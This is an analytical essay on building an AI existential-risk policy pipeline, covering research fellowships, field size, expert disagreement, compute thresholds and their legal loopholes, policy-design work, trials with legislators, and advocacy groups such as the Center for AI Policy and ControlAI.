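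MATS, a mentoring programme with fellows in Berkeley and London, includes policy streams that come close to policy design. McKenna Fitzgerald of the think tank RAND runs one in which fellows work out what kinds of incident might open a policy window, sketch responses to each, and identify the legal powers those responses would require. Much like Kingdon, Fitzgerald expects windows to open faster than anyone can write legislation. Earlier fellows worked on preparing for AI-enabled biological attacks and for AI-driven unemployment. The stream's mentors meet their fellows for one or two hours a week.

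### What happens to the fellows

The 2023 fellows gave ERA an average score of 8.4 out of 10 for the knowledge they gained, but only 7.1 for research skills. One fellow rated the quality of the events at 9 and their organisation at 2. Scores like these can help staff improve the programme, but they don't show whether it changed anyone's career.

There is less evidence on careers. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* reports more than 200 fellows so far and includes 12 testimonials. In 2023, ERA's staff guessed from personal contact and quick online searches that about 80 per cent of earlier fellows still did relevant work and about 60 per cent did research, although most were still studying for degrees. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* reports that alumni have gone to the US, UK and EU governments, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, think tanks and universities, but gives no numbers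 for each destination.

None of this evidence includes a comparison group. Selective programmes choose people who would probably have done well anyway, so a comparison group could completely change how effective the programmes appear. Suppose 60 per cent of fellows later work in the field. If 40 per cent of all fellows would have done so without the fellowship, ERA spends £50,000 on stipends, at £10,000 each, for every additional worker. If 55 per cent would have, it spends £200,000. Both figures exclude staff and office costs.

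ERA had more than 600 applicants in 2023, so it could find out by drawing lots among finalists it finds hard to separate and following both groups for several years. Detecting a difference between 60 and 40 per cent with the usual statistical power would require about 95 people in each group, or roughly four cohorts of 24 fellows. That would take a long time, but ERA has already taught twice as many fellows as the study would need.

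### How many people do this work

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the latest detailed count, estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents in September 2025. Around 600 did technical work and 500 did non-technical work such as governance, policy and advocacy. The same author's estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

The author searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, and estimated each one's staff from its website. The result is a count of people at AI safety organisations. One academic objected that it leaves out many researchers in universities, including Chinese institutes, who work on safety without using the label. It also overcounts. It lists 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but one of the centre's staff thought perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to transformative AI.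 The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

Only 161 of the 489 people on the non-technical list work at organisations in the "research" category. Another 85 are at the EU's AI Office and the British and American government institutes, where much of the work is implementation. The research stage for AI policy may therefore employ a few hundred people at most. The count doesn't cover biosecurity or asteroids.

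### Researchers who disagree about the goal

More researchers won't help much if nobody knows what they should aim for. By 2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other experienced people. He found "very little consensus" on which goals would even do more good than harm, and perhaps less consensus than a few years earlier. He thought agreement was easier to reach in biosecurity.

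In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people with relevant knowledge how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, and 107 replied. The survey also asked for their "theory of victory", meaning the main plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI. It dated quickly, and in a comment on *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one author regretted that it came just before ChatGPT and the policy windows that followed.

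A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, has a narrower sample of 59 people who attended an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026. Of these, 43 said the community should direct more resources to the risk of AI-enabled takeovers by humans, such as a permanent authoritarian state. On takeover by misaligned AI, those who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned towards fewer. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

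One attendee complained that those invited represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about the subject, and that the organisers had given them memos in favour of the option that came top. The organisers replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading the memos. The question was also ambiguous, so some respondents may have assumed a fixed budget while others may have wanted more of everything.

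Researchers agree much more about particular precautions. In 2023, GovAI asked 92 experts what AGI companies should do, and 51 replied. On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 proposals, and 98 per cent supported risk assessments before a model's release and audits by third parties. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) also found wide support for outside scrutiny, early testing and transparency. These measures would be useful under many different strategies, so people can support them without agreeing on a theory of victory. But such broad agreement doesn't help a minister who has time for only a few proposals decide which to pursue.

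Muehlhauser advised building skills and credibility for a future "crunch time", which he thought would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. The median respondent in the 2026 survey gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2033. On that timeline, a student starting a doctorate now has little time to become a senior official. A few of the 17 people interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* complained that the field already spends too much time on theories of impact. Their complaint is reasonable for a measure that takes few resources and is easy to reverse, but a mistake about the goal of a treaty or a national AI project could do serious damage.

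### Probabilities as a basis for policy

Some critics think the field's findings shouldn't guide policy even when researchers agree. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) by considering three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers use the frequency of similar past events, but there is no such record for human extinction by AI. Physicists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from a well-tested theory, but there is no comparable theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, but forecasters earn trust by being right about common events, which is little evidence that they can predict an event that has never happened.

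Estimates of existential risk from AI vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. According to a commenter on the leaders' survey, the middle 90 per cent of non-zero estimates in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for extinction by AI before 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37 per cent. With eight billion people alive, that range implies between about 7,600 and three billion expected deaths. Depending on which estimate it used, a government could justify almost any policy or almost none.

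Asking more experts doesn't solve this. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. It gave over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses as examples of such an outcome. A single severe hurricane can cause losses on that scale, so an official can't tell from the probabilities whether to prepare for mass death or for large financial losses.

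The best reply is that governments can't avoid judgements of this kind. A ministry that ignores a risk is treating it as small, whether or not it writes down a number. Rough estimates can also be enough to justify a cheap policy, because the policy may be worth having across most of the estimated range. They are a poor basis for expensive or coercive policies, where Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is hard to answer.

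### When the response is the danger

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that existential risk research could make catastrophe more likely. They call this "response risk", the danger that a response recommended by the field does net harm. Governments could use fear of extinction to justify emergency powers that they never give back. In the US, the nuclear threat led to greater secrecy and left the decision to launch with one person. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster.

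Cremer and Kemp blame part of the danger on the field's founding ideas, which measure a catastrophe by the future value it would destroy. Bostrom, for instance, gives a one per cent chance to a future with 10⁵⁴ people. If a policy cuts the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰, the expected gain is 0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰, or 10³² lives. Almost any harm to people alive today looks small beside that. Such assumptions can reach governments unnoticed. They point out that Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* recommended research on safe AGI rather than delaying its development, and that a report for British policymakers repeated the advice. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their moral assumptions and let the public help judge the resulting policies.

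Much existential-risk policy doesn't depend on these assumptions. People with very different values can support asteroid surveys or respirator stockpiles, and Cremer and Kemp accept that most people would agree extinction is worth avoiding. The field has also changed. The summit guests' strong interest in authoritarian takeovers overlaps with Cremer and Kemp's own fears. The field's leading organisations no longer all treat stopping as impossible, since MIRI now says that humanity should not build AI systems that could lead to extinction until it is justifiably confident of a good outcome. But a halt carries response risk too, because somebody would have to monitor every large collection of chips in the world.

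## Policy design: turning a finding into a proposal that can be adopted

In the mid-2010s a small team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, spent a year taking policy ideas to the British government. They drew up hundreds of options and held more than a dozen meetings with politicians, political advisers and civil servants. Officials agreed more readily than the team expected that new technologies could bring unprecedented risks. The team's report circulated through several departments, and the team was invited to write a chapter on existential risk for the chief scientist's annual report. But the team had little to offer on what the government should do, and the officials expected the team to work that out.

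The team had succeeded at translation, which means restating findings in a form that a particular decision-maker can use, but they had not yet done the policy design. Translation helps an official understand the problem, but she still needs a document she can sign. Producing that document is policy design, and it calls for different people, such as lawyers, budget analysts and people who know which agency does what.

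### What a proposal contains

Suppose researchers find that governments don't know who owns the chips used to train large AI systems, and their paper suggests that owners could register them. Before a legislature can adopt that idea, somebody has to supply:

- an authority, meaning the agency that will keep the register and has the legal power to do so
- definitions of which chips count, and of whether a company that rents chips "owns" them
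- a duty, such as filing a report every January
- a threshold, so that a university laboratory with eight chips can ignore the rule
- a penalty for owners who don't file
- an estimate of what the register will cost the government and the owners
- draft text that says all this in the form the legislature uses

Jason Green-Lowe, a former product safety litigator, ran the Center for AI Policy, a now-closed Washington advocacy group. He gives a version of the chip register that covers part of the list and that an official can cost and dispute. The Department of Energy would hire three full-time staff to collect and analyse annual reports on the location of every Nvidia A100 and H100 AI chip.

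Drafting legislation forces choices that a paper can avoid. When the Center for AI Policy showed its model legislation to congressional staff, the staff often asked which department would run the proposed office. The group studied the organisation charts of three departments and talked to people at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It learned that NIST does not regulate anyone and had no interest in hosting enforcement, a reluctance that a literature review would probably have missed. It concluded that the Commerce Department would need a new office, which Senator Mitt Romney also proposed in December 2024.

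A designer also has to compare the proposal with its alternatives. One member of the Oxford team, a former climate scientist, had often seen scientists skip this step. They would notice that road transport emissions were rising and go straight to promoting a biofuel quota, without asking what else would cut emissions or who would object.

### Two proposals that came too early

British officials set aside most of the Oxford team's ideas at once, usually because they would require spending or lose political support. For example, disaster shelters seemed too weird, and more immigration was too unpopular. The team looked harder at two ideas with fewer of these drawbacks, both ways of informing policymakers about what experts thought of new technologies.

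The more ambitious idea was an international panel on biotechnological risk, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The climate panel summarises research in a field whose members largely agree, whereas biologists disagreed about whether some dangerous experiments should go ahead. Biologists also had different incentives, since their warnings might bring them new restrictions, while climate scientists' warnings had brought them more funding. Steve Stedman, a former UN assistant secretary-general, had already asked more than fifty experts about such a panel. He found no senior scientist willing to champion it and returned what was left of the money he had received to set it up.

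The other idea was a parliamentary inquiry into unprecedented technological risk. The government must reply to a select committee's report, so an inquiry could have forced it to take a position. But committees mostly summarise what witnesses tell them, and witnesses would have had little research on possible responses to draw on. Both proposals depended on a consensus that did not exist, so better drafting would not have saved them. The team decided that both were premature, and turned to identifying responses and building support for action on the problem.

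### The training-compute threshold

Models trained with more computation are usually more capable. Developers can estimate how much computation they will use before training starts, but they can test a model's capabilities only once it exists.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute an even more distant one. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) therefore use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

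President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Various scholars and AI companies had already backed the idea of such a threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, which changes which companies the rule covers. The 3,200 chips that would reach the EU threshold in 90 days would run for about 7 million chip-hours in total. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour per chip, a training run at the EU threshold would cost about $14 million, and one at the American threshold about $140 million.

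Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many companies, including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a minimum cost of $100 million, but the governor vetoed it. The state's later law, SB 53, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and puts its heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold.

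| | US Executive Order 14110 | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What it triggers | Reports to the Commerce Department on training plans, security and the results of safety tests | Notice to the European Commission within two weeks, model evaluations, work to reduce systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity | A public report at release and reports of critical safety incidents; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
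| Penalty | None in the order itself | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Status | Revoked January 2025 | In force; these duties began in August 2025 | In force since January 2026 |

None of these rules bans a model for crossing the compute threshold. That partly answers the investor Ben Horowitz, quoted in ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, who asked what would happen if curing cancer took 10²⁶ operations. Under the order, the developer would have had to file some reports. The EU's rule requires more work, so a badly chosen threshold burdens developers more there.

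### How a threshold leaks

A threshold's wording determines what counts towards it. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a basic model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve its reasoning. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but a lawyer could argue that only the first training run counts. The executive order left this unclear. The EU counts the "cumulative" computation used in training, and California expressly includes later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples).

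Better wording can close that gap, but others remain. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines ways to get a highly capable model with training compute below the legal threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models or expand an old one. Counting the fine-tuning compute towards the threshold hardly helps, because it is typically less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, known as distillation, to get comparable abilities while staying below the threshold.

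Developers can also avoid a training threshold by using more computation after training. A finished model often solves harder problems if it works on each one for longer, and this computation, called inference, doesn't count toward the training total. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes duties based on inference. It adds that the AI Act's exemptions for models a company uses only internally make the problem worse.

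More efficient training weakens the proxy even if everybody obeys the law in good faith. If a given capability needs C₀ operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it needs:

C(t) = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

*The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 for g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in about two years at the low estimate and about seven months at the high one. A single chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second can do roughly 1.3 × 10²² in a year. The requirement would fall to that level in about eight years at the low estimate and a little over two at the high one. These calculations extrapolate past trends and may be badly wrong, but even the slower decline would be fast compared with the pace of legislation.

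Repeatedly lowering the compute threshold, the obvious fix, also catches more harmless models. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism applies most strongly to thresholds that only a new statute can change. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act, and can also designate a model below it as a systemic risk. In California, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but the legislature has to pass them.

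Adding a second test can help or hurt, depending on whether "and" or "or" joins it to the first. SB 1047 covered models that took 10²⁶ operations *and* $100 million to train. At the prices used above, a 30 per cent fall in the cost of computing would have brought a model exactly at the operations threshold below $100 million, so the bill would no longer have covered it. With "or", the model would have stayed covered.

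The law firm Cravath (2026) lists other ways to sort AI models, including benchmark scores, revenue and numbers of users. Heim and Koessler also discuss "effective compute", which adjusts the total for better training methods. That would track capability more closely, but the improvement is hard to measure, with estimates ranging from 3 to 60. A raw count is still a reasonable filter for large new models, but it is a poor test of whether a model is safe, and legislators should expect to revise it.

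### Eleven orphaned policies

People have drafted policies for compute thresholds. In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven other ideas, which he called orphaned policies, that as far as he knew nobody had developed fully.

| Idea | What was missing |
|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Wording for a company's charter or bylaws, and somebody to ask a company to adopt it |
| Antitrust waiver so that rival developers can agree safety standards | A letter for the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division to sign |
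| Strict liability for harm caused by AI | Bill text for each of the 50 states |
| Visas for AI researchers | A choice of people, visa types and responsible official, then a bill or regulation |
| Compulsory insurance for developers | The minimum cover, deductibles and exclusions, and a sample policy |
| Public grants for safety research | An estimate of how much money researchers could use well, and on what |
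| International crisis hotline | Rules on who staffs it, what counts as a crisis and what to do if nobody answers |
| Compute monitoring | Inspectors, penalties, and the cost and timetable of the chip features needed |
| Limits on lethal autonomous weapons | Treaty text and a sound definition |
| Industry standards | Companies' promises to follow NIST's voluntary framework, and checklists to test them |
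| Access to models for outside researchers | Who qualifies, how much access they get and what restrictions a company may impose |

The weapons entry shows that a specific detail can still need work. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested banning autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of small anti-personnel drones. Green-Lowe thinks the figure came from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls. An engineer might well build a deadly drone of 300 grams or a harmless one of 500, so someone would have to work out the limit again.

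The list is already dated, because in September 2026 the US announced a channel with China for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Green-Lowe's questions about staff and authority still apply to the channel.

One reader replied that a field should propose far more policies than it drafts, and that each stage of a pipeline should filter out weak ideas, because a few policies do most of the good and some that look promising turn out to be useless or harmful. The reader, who admitted having no policy background, thought only three of the eleven were clearly good and worth pursuing now: the antitrust waiver, the hotline and compute monitoring. Among the reader's objections to the others were that extra visas might help spies and that insurance might make developers careless.

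Green-Lowe accepted that a field might need five or ten times as many ideas as drafts. But because having an idea should be quick and drafting it is slow, he thought a field had gone wrong if it spent most of its time on ideas and never picked any to draft. He also knew of no organisation that specialised in turning general proposals into legislation.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a rough draft is a good way to filter ideas before anyone writes a full bill. A two-page draft of the visa proposal, for example, would have to specify who may enter and who checks them, which would quickly reveal the spying problem.

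### Briefs, model bills, consultations and policy teams

Funders can pay for several kinds of design work. A policy brief, usually a page or two, mostly translates research for policymakers, although it can include a specific recommendation. A model bill supplies the text of a proposed law. It can be only a few pages long, since professional drafters in Congress tidy up the language before a member introduces it. The Center for AI Policy published a model bill in April 2025, the Responsible AI Act, with testing requirements for advanced systems.

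One advantage of replying to a government consultation is that officials have already asked the question and chosen the authority. But a reply competes with many others (the White House received 10,068 comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025), so it has to offer something unusual, such as wording officials can use.

The six cases in CSER's guide cover much of this range. The centre's researchers gave evidence on AI to the House of Lords, worked on a parliamentary bill, and helped international organisations set up systems for spotting future risks. They also founded an all-party group of British parliamentarians, advised the Cabinet Office, and organised a workshop for the Biological Weapons Convention.

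The House of Lords case began with an open call for evidence. The researchers worked in a shared document, collected established and new findings as bullet points, and drew a diagram of how the topics related. They then cut the result down to a concise paper. When the committee sent further questions, the researcher with the relevant expertise drafted each answer and got the co-authors' agreement before sending it. Later, the researchers held workshops with other institutions and wrote articles for the press. Nearly all of the researchers' work was translation, and the committee turned the evidence into recommendations.

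The bill took different skills. The team wrote a briefing paper to win support, then kept a database of parliamentarians' interests and history. They recruited allies at roundtables and other events, and found people to campaign and raise money. The legal text was perhaps the easiest part to get help with, because Parliament's staff provided templates and drafting help before the bill was presented. The guide calls it a "UK Government Bill", but bills that outsiders and sympathetic members promote this way are normally private members' bills, and most of those fail unless ministers give them parliamentary time.

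The guide's evidence is mainly interviews with the centre's own experts, and the centre chose cases it considered successful. The guide's practical advice is more useful. For example, researchers should say clearly when a number is only an estimate, and anyone who asks for more money for one thing could name another that should get less. Academic papers rarely name something to cut, and doing so would save a treasury official some work.

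A research centre can also hire its own policy staff, who can ask its scientists what a definition should cover. Otherwise it can pass the idea to government analysts, as the climate scientist Drew Shindell did with measures against pollutants. The US State Department largely developed the resulting Climate and Clean Air Coalition, and Shindell stayed on as a scientific adviser. This works well if an official wants the idea. The Oxford team, however, found plenty of interest but nobody inside government to take over the work.

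### Trials with legislators

Researchers have tested some of these methods in randomised trials, though on health and family policy. *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott and colleagues, 2021) reports the most relevant trial, which randomised 96 offices in the US Congress and, separately, 226 researchers. The trial's staff asked each office in the treatment group what it was working on and what evidence it needed. They then trained a team of suitable researchers, matched it to the office and arranged meetings. Control offices received publicly available research material, and control researchers received a standard course on policy engagement.

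Over six months the offices introduced 405 bills on children and families, of which 108 contained research language such as references to studies or calls for data. In the treatment group, 23.3 per cent more offices introduced a bill with such language than in the control group. Offices in the two groups were equally likely to introduce a child or family bill, as the trial's designers intended. Researchers in the control group did less policy work as the trial went on, while those in the treatment group maintained theirs.

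The survey results were weaker. Treated offices valued research for understanding issues 7 per cent more than control offices did. Crowley and colleagues found no difference in how much the offices valued it for defending positions they already held or for deciding what a policy should contain. The second of these uses is the closest to policy design. The one positive result had a p-value of 0.04, and with three measures, the probability of getting at least one such result by luck is above 10 per cent. The bill count is firmer because it doesn't depend on what staff told the researchers, but people who mention studies in a bill can still misread them.

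*To Support Evidence-Based Policymaking, Bring Researchers and Policymakers Together* (2023), by two of the researchers behind the trial, argues that such language matters. In 30 years of federal bills on behavioural health, those that cited scientific evidence were over three times as likely to become law. The difference may be due more to the sponsors than to the citations, since an office with enough staff to find studies can probably also do more to win votes.

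Emails are much cheaper than meetings. Scott, Collier and colleagues (2023), in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, emailed short research summaries to 3,034 state legislators' offices during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each office received up to 75 emails over about a year, while 1,016 other offices received none. Legislators who got the emails wrote 24 per cent more social media posts that used research language about COVID-19. The trial did not measure whether their bills changed.

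The format of a brief may matter less than writers expect. In *Effectively communicating with local policymakers*, Dodson, Parks and colleagues (2024) showed American local officials one of four briefs on zoning and obesity: a conventional one, one that told a story, one that presented risks with simple figures, and one that combined the story and the figures. No version clearly did better than the others, and 42 per cent of the officials said they were likely to use the one they saw. Only 331 of the 7,950 invited officials finished the survey, so the share among all officials is probably lower. Those who cared about local data were far more likely to say they would use a brief. Local data are hard to provide for human extinction, but a brief can at least report local preparedness, such as the number of respirators in a county's hospital.

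An earlier pilot of the matching programme hints at what legislators want. Ten congressional offices made 79 requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy* reports that the most common kind, at 37 per cent, was for a review of possible ways to prevent a problem, while 23 per cent were for summaries of its causes. Existential-risk groups could test whether policy design helps by sending a brief to a set of offices, attaching a draft clause for half of them, and comparing how often each half used the idea in a bill.

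## Advocacy: winning the attention and support of decision-makers

Even a brief with a draft clause attached has to compete with everything else in a congressional inbox. Jason Green-Lowe estimated that a staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year for each AI proposal. A staffer who works 3,000 hours a year on six policy areas has 500 hours for each area. If technology is one area and covers 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if 25 AI proposals are circulating, each gets one hour, before interruptions. The inputs are guesses, and a few staffers spend hours every week on AI, but the typical one doesn't have time to read a 50-page report on computing thresholds.

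A proposal to restrict AI companies also has organised opponents. Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024. The cost of a new rule would fall on a handful of firms, so each has a good reason to fight it. Few people would campaign for the rule, because its benefit would be spread thinly across the public.

Most congressional offices also want to know who else supports a bill, because they save their effort for bills that might pass. Staff often asked Green-Lowe's group, the Center for AI Policy, what other organisations thought of its proposals. Officials are more likely to take a request seriously when three unconnected groups make it, although a researcher would see the second and third requests as repetition. In the 2026 essay *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of the French think tank CeSIA asks funders to stop treating such repetition as waste.

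### Four levels of support

The essay numbers the four steps in its pipeline for a single policymaker:

- Level 0, aware: they know that serious people think AI is a big problem.
- Level 1, convinced: they believe that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2, engaged: they actively push for policies to reduce it.
- Level 3, champion: they keep pushing when it costs them something or leaves them isolated.

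By mid-2026, according to a tracker, 40 of the 535 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control over AI, a number that had doubled roughly every five and a half months since early 2023. The essay places these public discussions at Level 0 or 1. The writer himself estimates that there are "roughly 3" champions, that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums are below Level 0, and that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. He runs an organisation that sells this kind of conversation to funders, and he tells readers to discount his claims accordingly.

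*What Washington Says About AGI*, a separate count, found only about 20 members of Congress who took AGI seriously. One AI model searched for every member's public statements and another scored them, a method its author calls subjective and noisy. The list includes two Republican representatives, Rick Crawford and Brett Guthrie, who expect very powerful AI but worry only about losing a race to China. A briefing that persuades someone like them that AGI is near might make them want to build it faster, so the first level doesn't always lead to the second.

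The CeSIA essay gives three senators as examples of champions. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require advanced AI systems to be tested for loss of control before release. Bernie Sanders announced a bill in September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. One reader of the essay suggested reserving the word "champion" for a politician who persuades other politicians to support the cause. That definition seems more useful, because a senator can't pass a bill alone.

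### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

Four volunteers with no political experience launched the Center for AI Policy in June 2023. It grew to ten staff, including two lobbyists to cover all 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees. It advocated compulsory safety audits of the most advanced AI systems and a small government office that could block a release if the audit was inadequate.

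In two years, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) held 20 events and 406 meetings with congressional offices. In February 2025, it brought 14 university teams to Capitol Hill to demonstrate dangerous uses of AI to staff. Its plan for that year, described in *Support CAIP's advocacy work in 2025*, was to meet with congressional offices, comment on other people's bills, build coalitions, and organize rallies and phone banks.

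The group reported that three offices accepted its changes to their draft bills, for example to protect a safety office's independence. None of those bills passed. The group kept the offices' names secret, as Washington etiquette requires, so outsiders can't check how much the changes mattered. A former employee wrote that nobody really knows what effect the group had.

The full team cost about $1.6 million a year, nearly all for salaries and health insurance. The group averaged about six staff, so it probably spent a little under $2 million in total. If the meetings had been its only output, each would have cost nearly $5,000.

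In 2024 some donors gave the group six-figure sums after a half-hour call. A year later the main AI safety funders turned it down, and by May 2025 it had $150,000 left, about one month's costs. It closed soon afterwards. Green-Lowe's series *An Activist View of AI Governance* blames grantmakers who come mostly from research and judge applications too informally, and argues more broadly that the field underfunds advocacy. Other people who knew the funders blamed the group itself, mainly for hiring too quickly and putting people in jobs that didn't suit them. Two founding members had also left early. These explanations could both be true, since a funder who already doubts that lobbying works is less likely to overlook a lobbying group's staff problems.

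### ControlAI and its 125 signatures

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it had no political contacts. Its advisers meet politicians to explain the risk of extinction, then ask them to sign a public statement. By May 2026 it had 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings, as lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of the politicians it met who had not already backed the campaign, about 48.5 per cent signed afterwards. Around three staff did this work in the UK.

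Lgonza compares ControlAI's campaign with eight others. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, took about five and a half years to win the support of 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on European Union membership, gained the support of 87 MPs in a year, with help from rich and well-connected backers. ControlAI's recruitment looks fast beside these. However, lgonza chose the comparisons and belongs to a community that ControlAI staff helped to found.

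The comparison also treats ControlAI's request as more demanding than it is. The statement calls superintelligence a threat to national security and mentions extinction in its first sentence, but it asks the government to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation", and a backbencher risks little by asking ministers to keep a promise. The one-in-two rate covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were probably more interested than those who didn't.

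Thirty-two of the 125 sit in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. They can help make the subject respectable but cannot vote on UK bills. The other 93 are at Westminster, divided almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 are MPs, or 7 per cent of the 650 in the Commons. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes a similar mix among the first people ControlAI met.

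Some signatories have gone on to secure two debates in the House of Lords, and 11 MPs from three parties backed an amendment that would let ministers order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP now in the Lords, leads the effort in Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI drafted, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that it is only a private member's bill. ControlAI has therefore moved some politicians to Level 2, but it has met few ministers, who control the parliamentary timetable.

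*ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* by Andrea (2026) says that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries, with fewer than 15 staff in total and what it calls a small budget. If each of the three UK advisers cost £80,000 a year (an illustrative figure), 16 months of their time would cost £320,000, or about £2,600 per signature. ControlAI argues that support in one country makes it easier to win support in the next, because advisers abroad can open by saying that dozens of British lawmakers have signed. One employee in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian parliament then held hearings on superintelligence at which ControlAI staff testified.

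### Statements, letters and votes

Expert statements take little effort. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and AI executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and ControlAI's statement for parliamentarians begins by citing it. A politician who signs ControlAI's statement can point to Nobel laureates instead of vouching for the science herself. But the 2023 statement proposed no action, so it could raise awareness and perhaps belief but gave engaged legislators no measure to vote for.

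A letter from a constituent is much less likely to win a politician's support than a meeting is. ControlAI's British supporters sent more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. The emails took the group little work once it had built the tool for sending them, and they may have made some politicians more willing to accept a meeting.

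Mass campaigns can still work on a larger scale. Starting in 2005, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a parliamentary motion in support. The government announced a climate bill after 18 months, and Parliament passed it in 2008. But Friends of the Earth had 120 to 150 staff, more than 100 allied organisations and a public that already accepted the problem was real, none of which campaigners on existential risk have.

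Changing voters' minds is harder than getting supporters to write. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) combined 49 field experiments, and its best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on which candidate Americans choose.

Longer conversations do a little better. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020) reports three experiments in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters. In one, arguments alone didn't change attitudes to immigrants. When canvassers also listened without judging and exchanged personal stories, attitudes shifted by 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, that would be two points.

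The CeSIA essay infers from experimental evidence on voters' feelings about immigrants that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff will achieve "almost nothing". That evidence is a poor guide to how officials respond to a briefing on an unfamiliar subject, and nobody has run a comparable experiment on extinction risk. Half of the British politicians ControlAI briefed signed its statement, but signing a statement is easier than changing a belief, so the essay could still be right.

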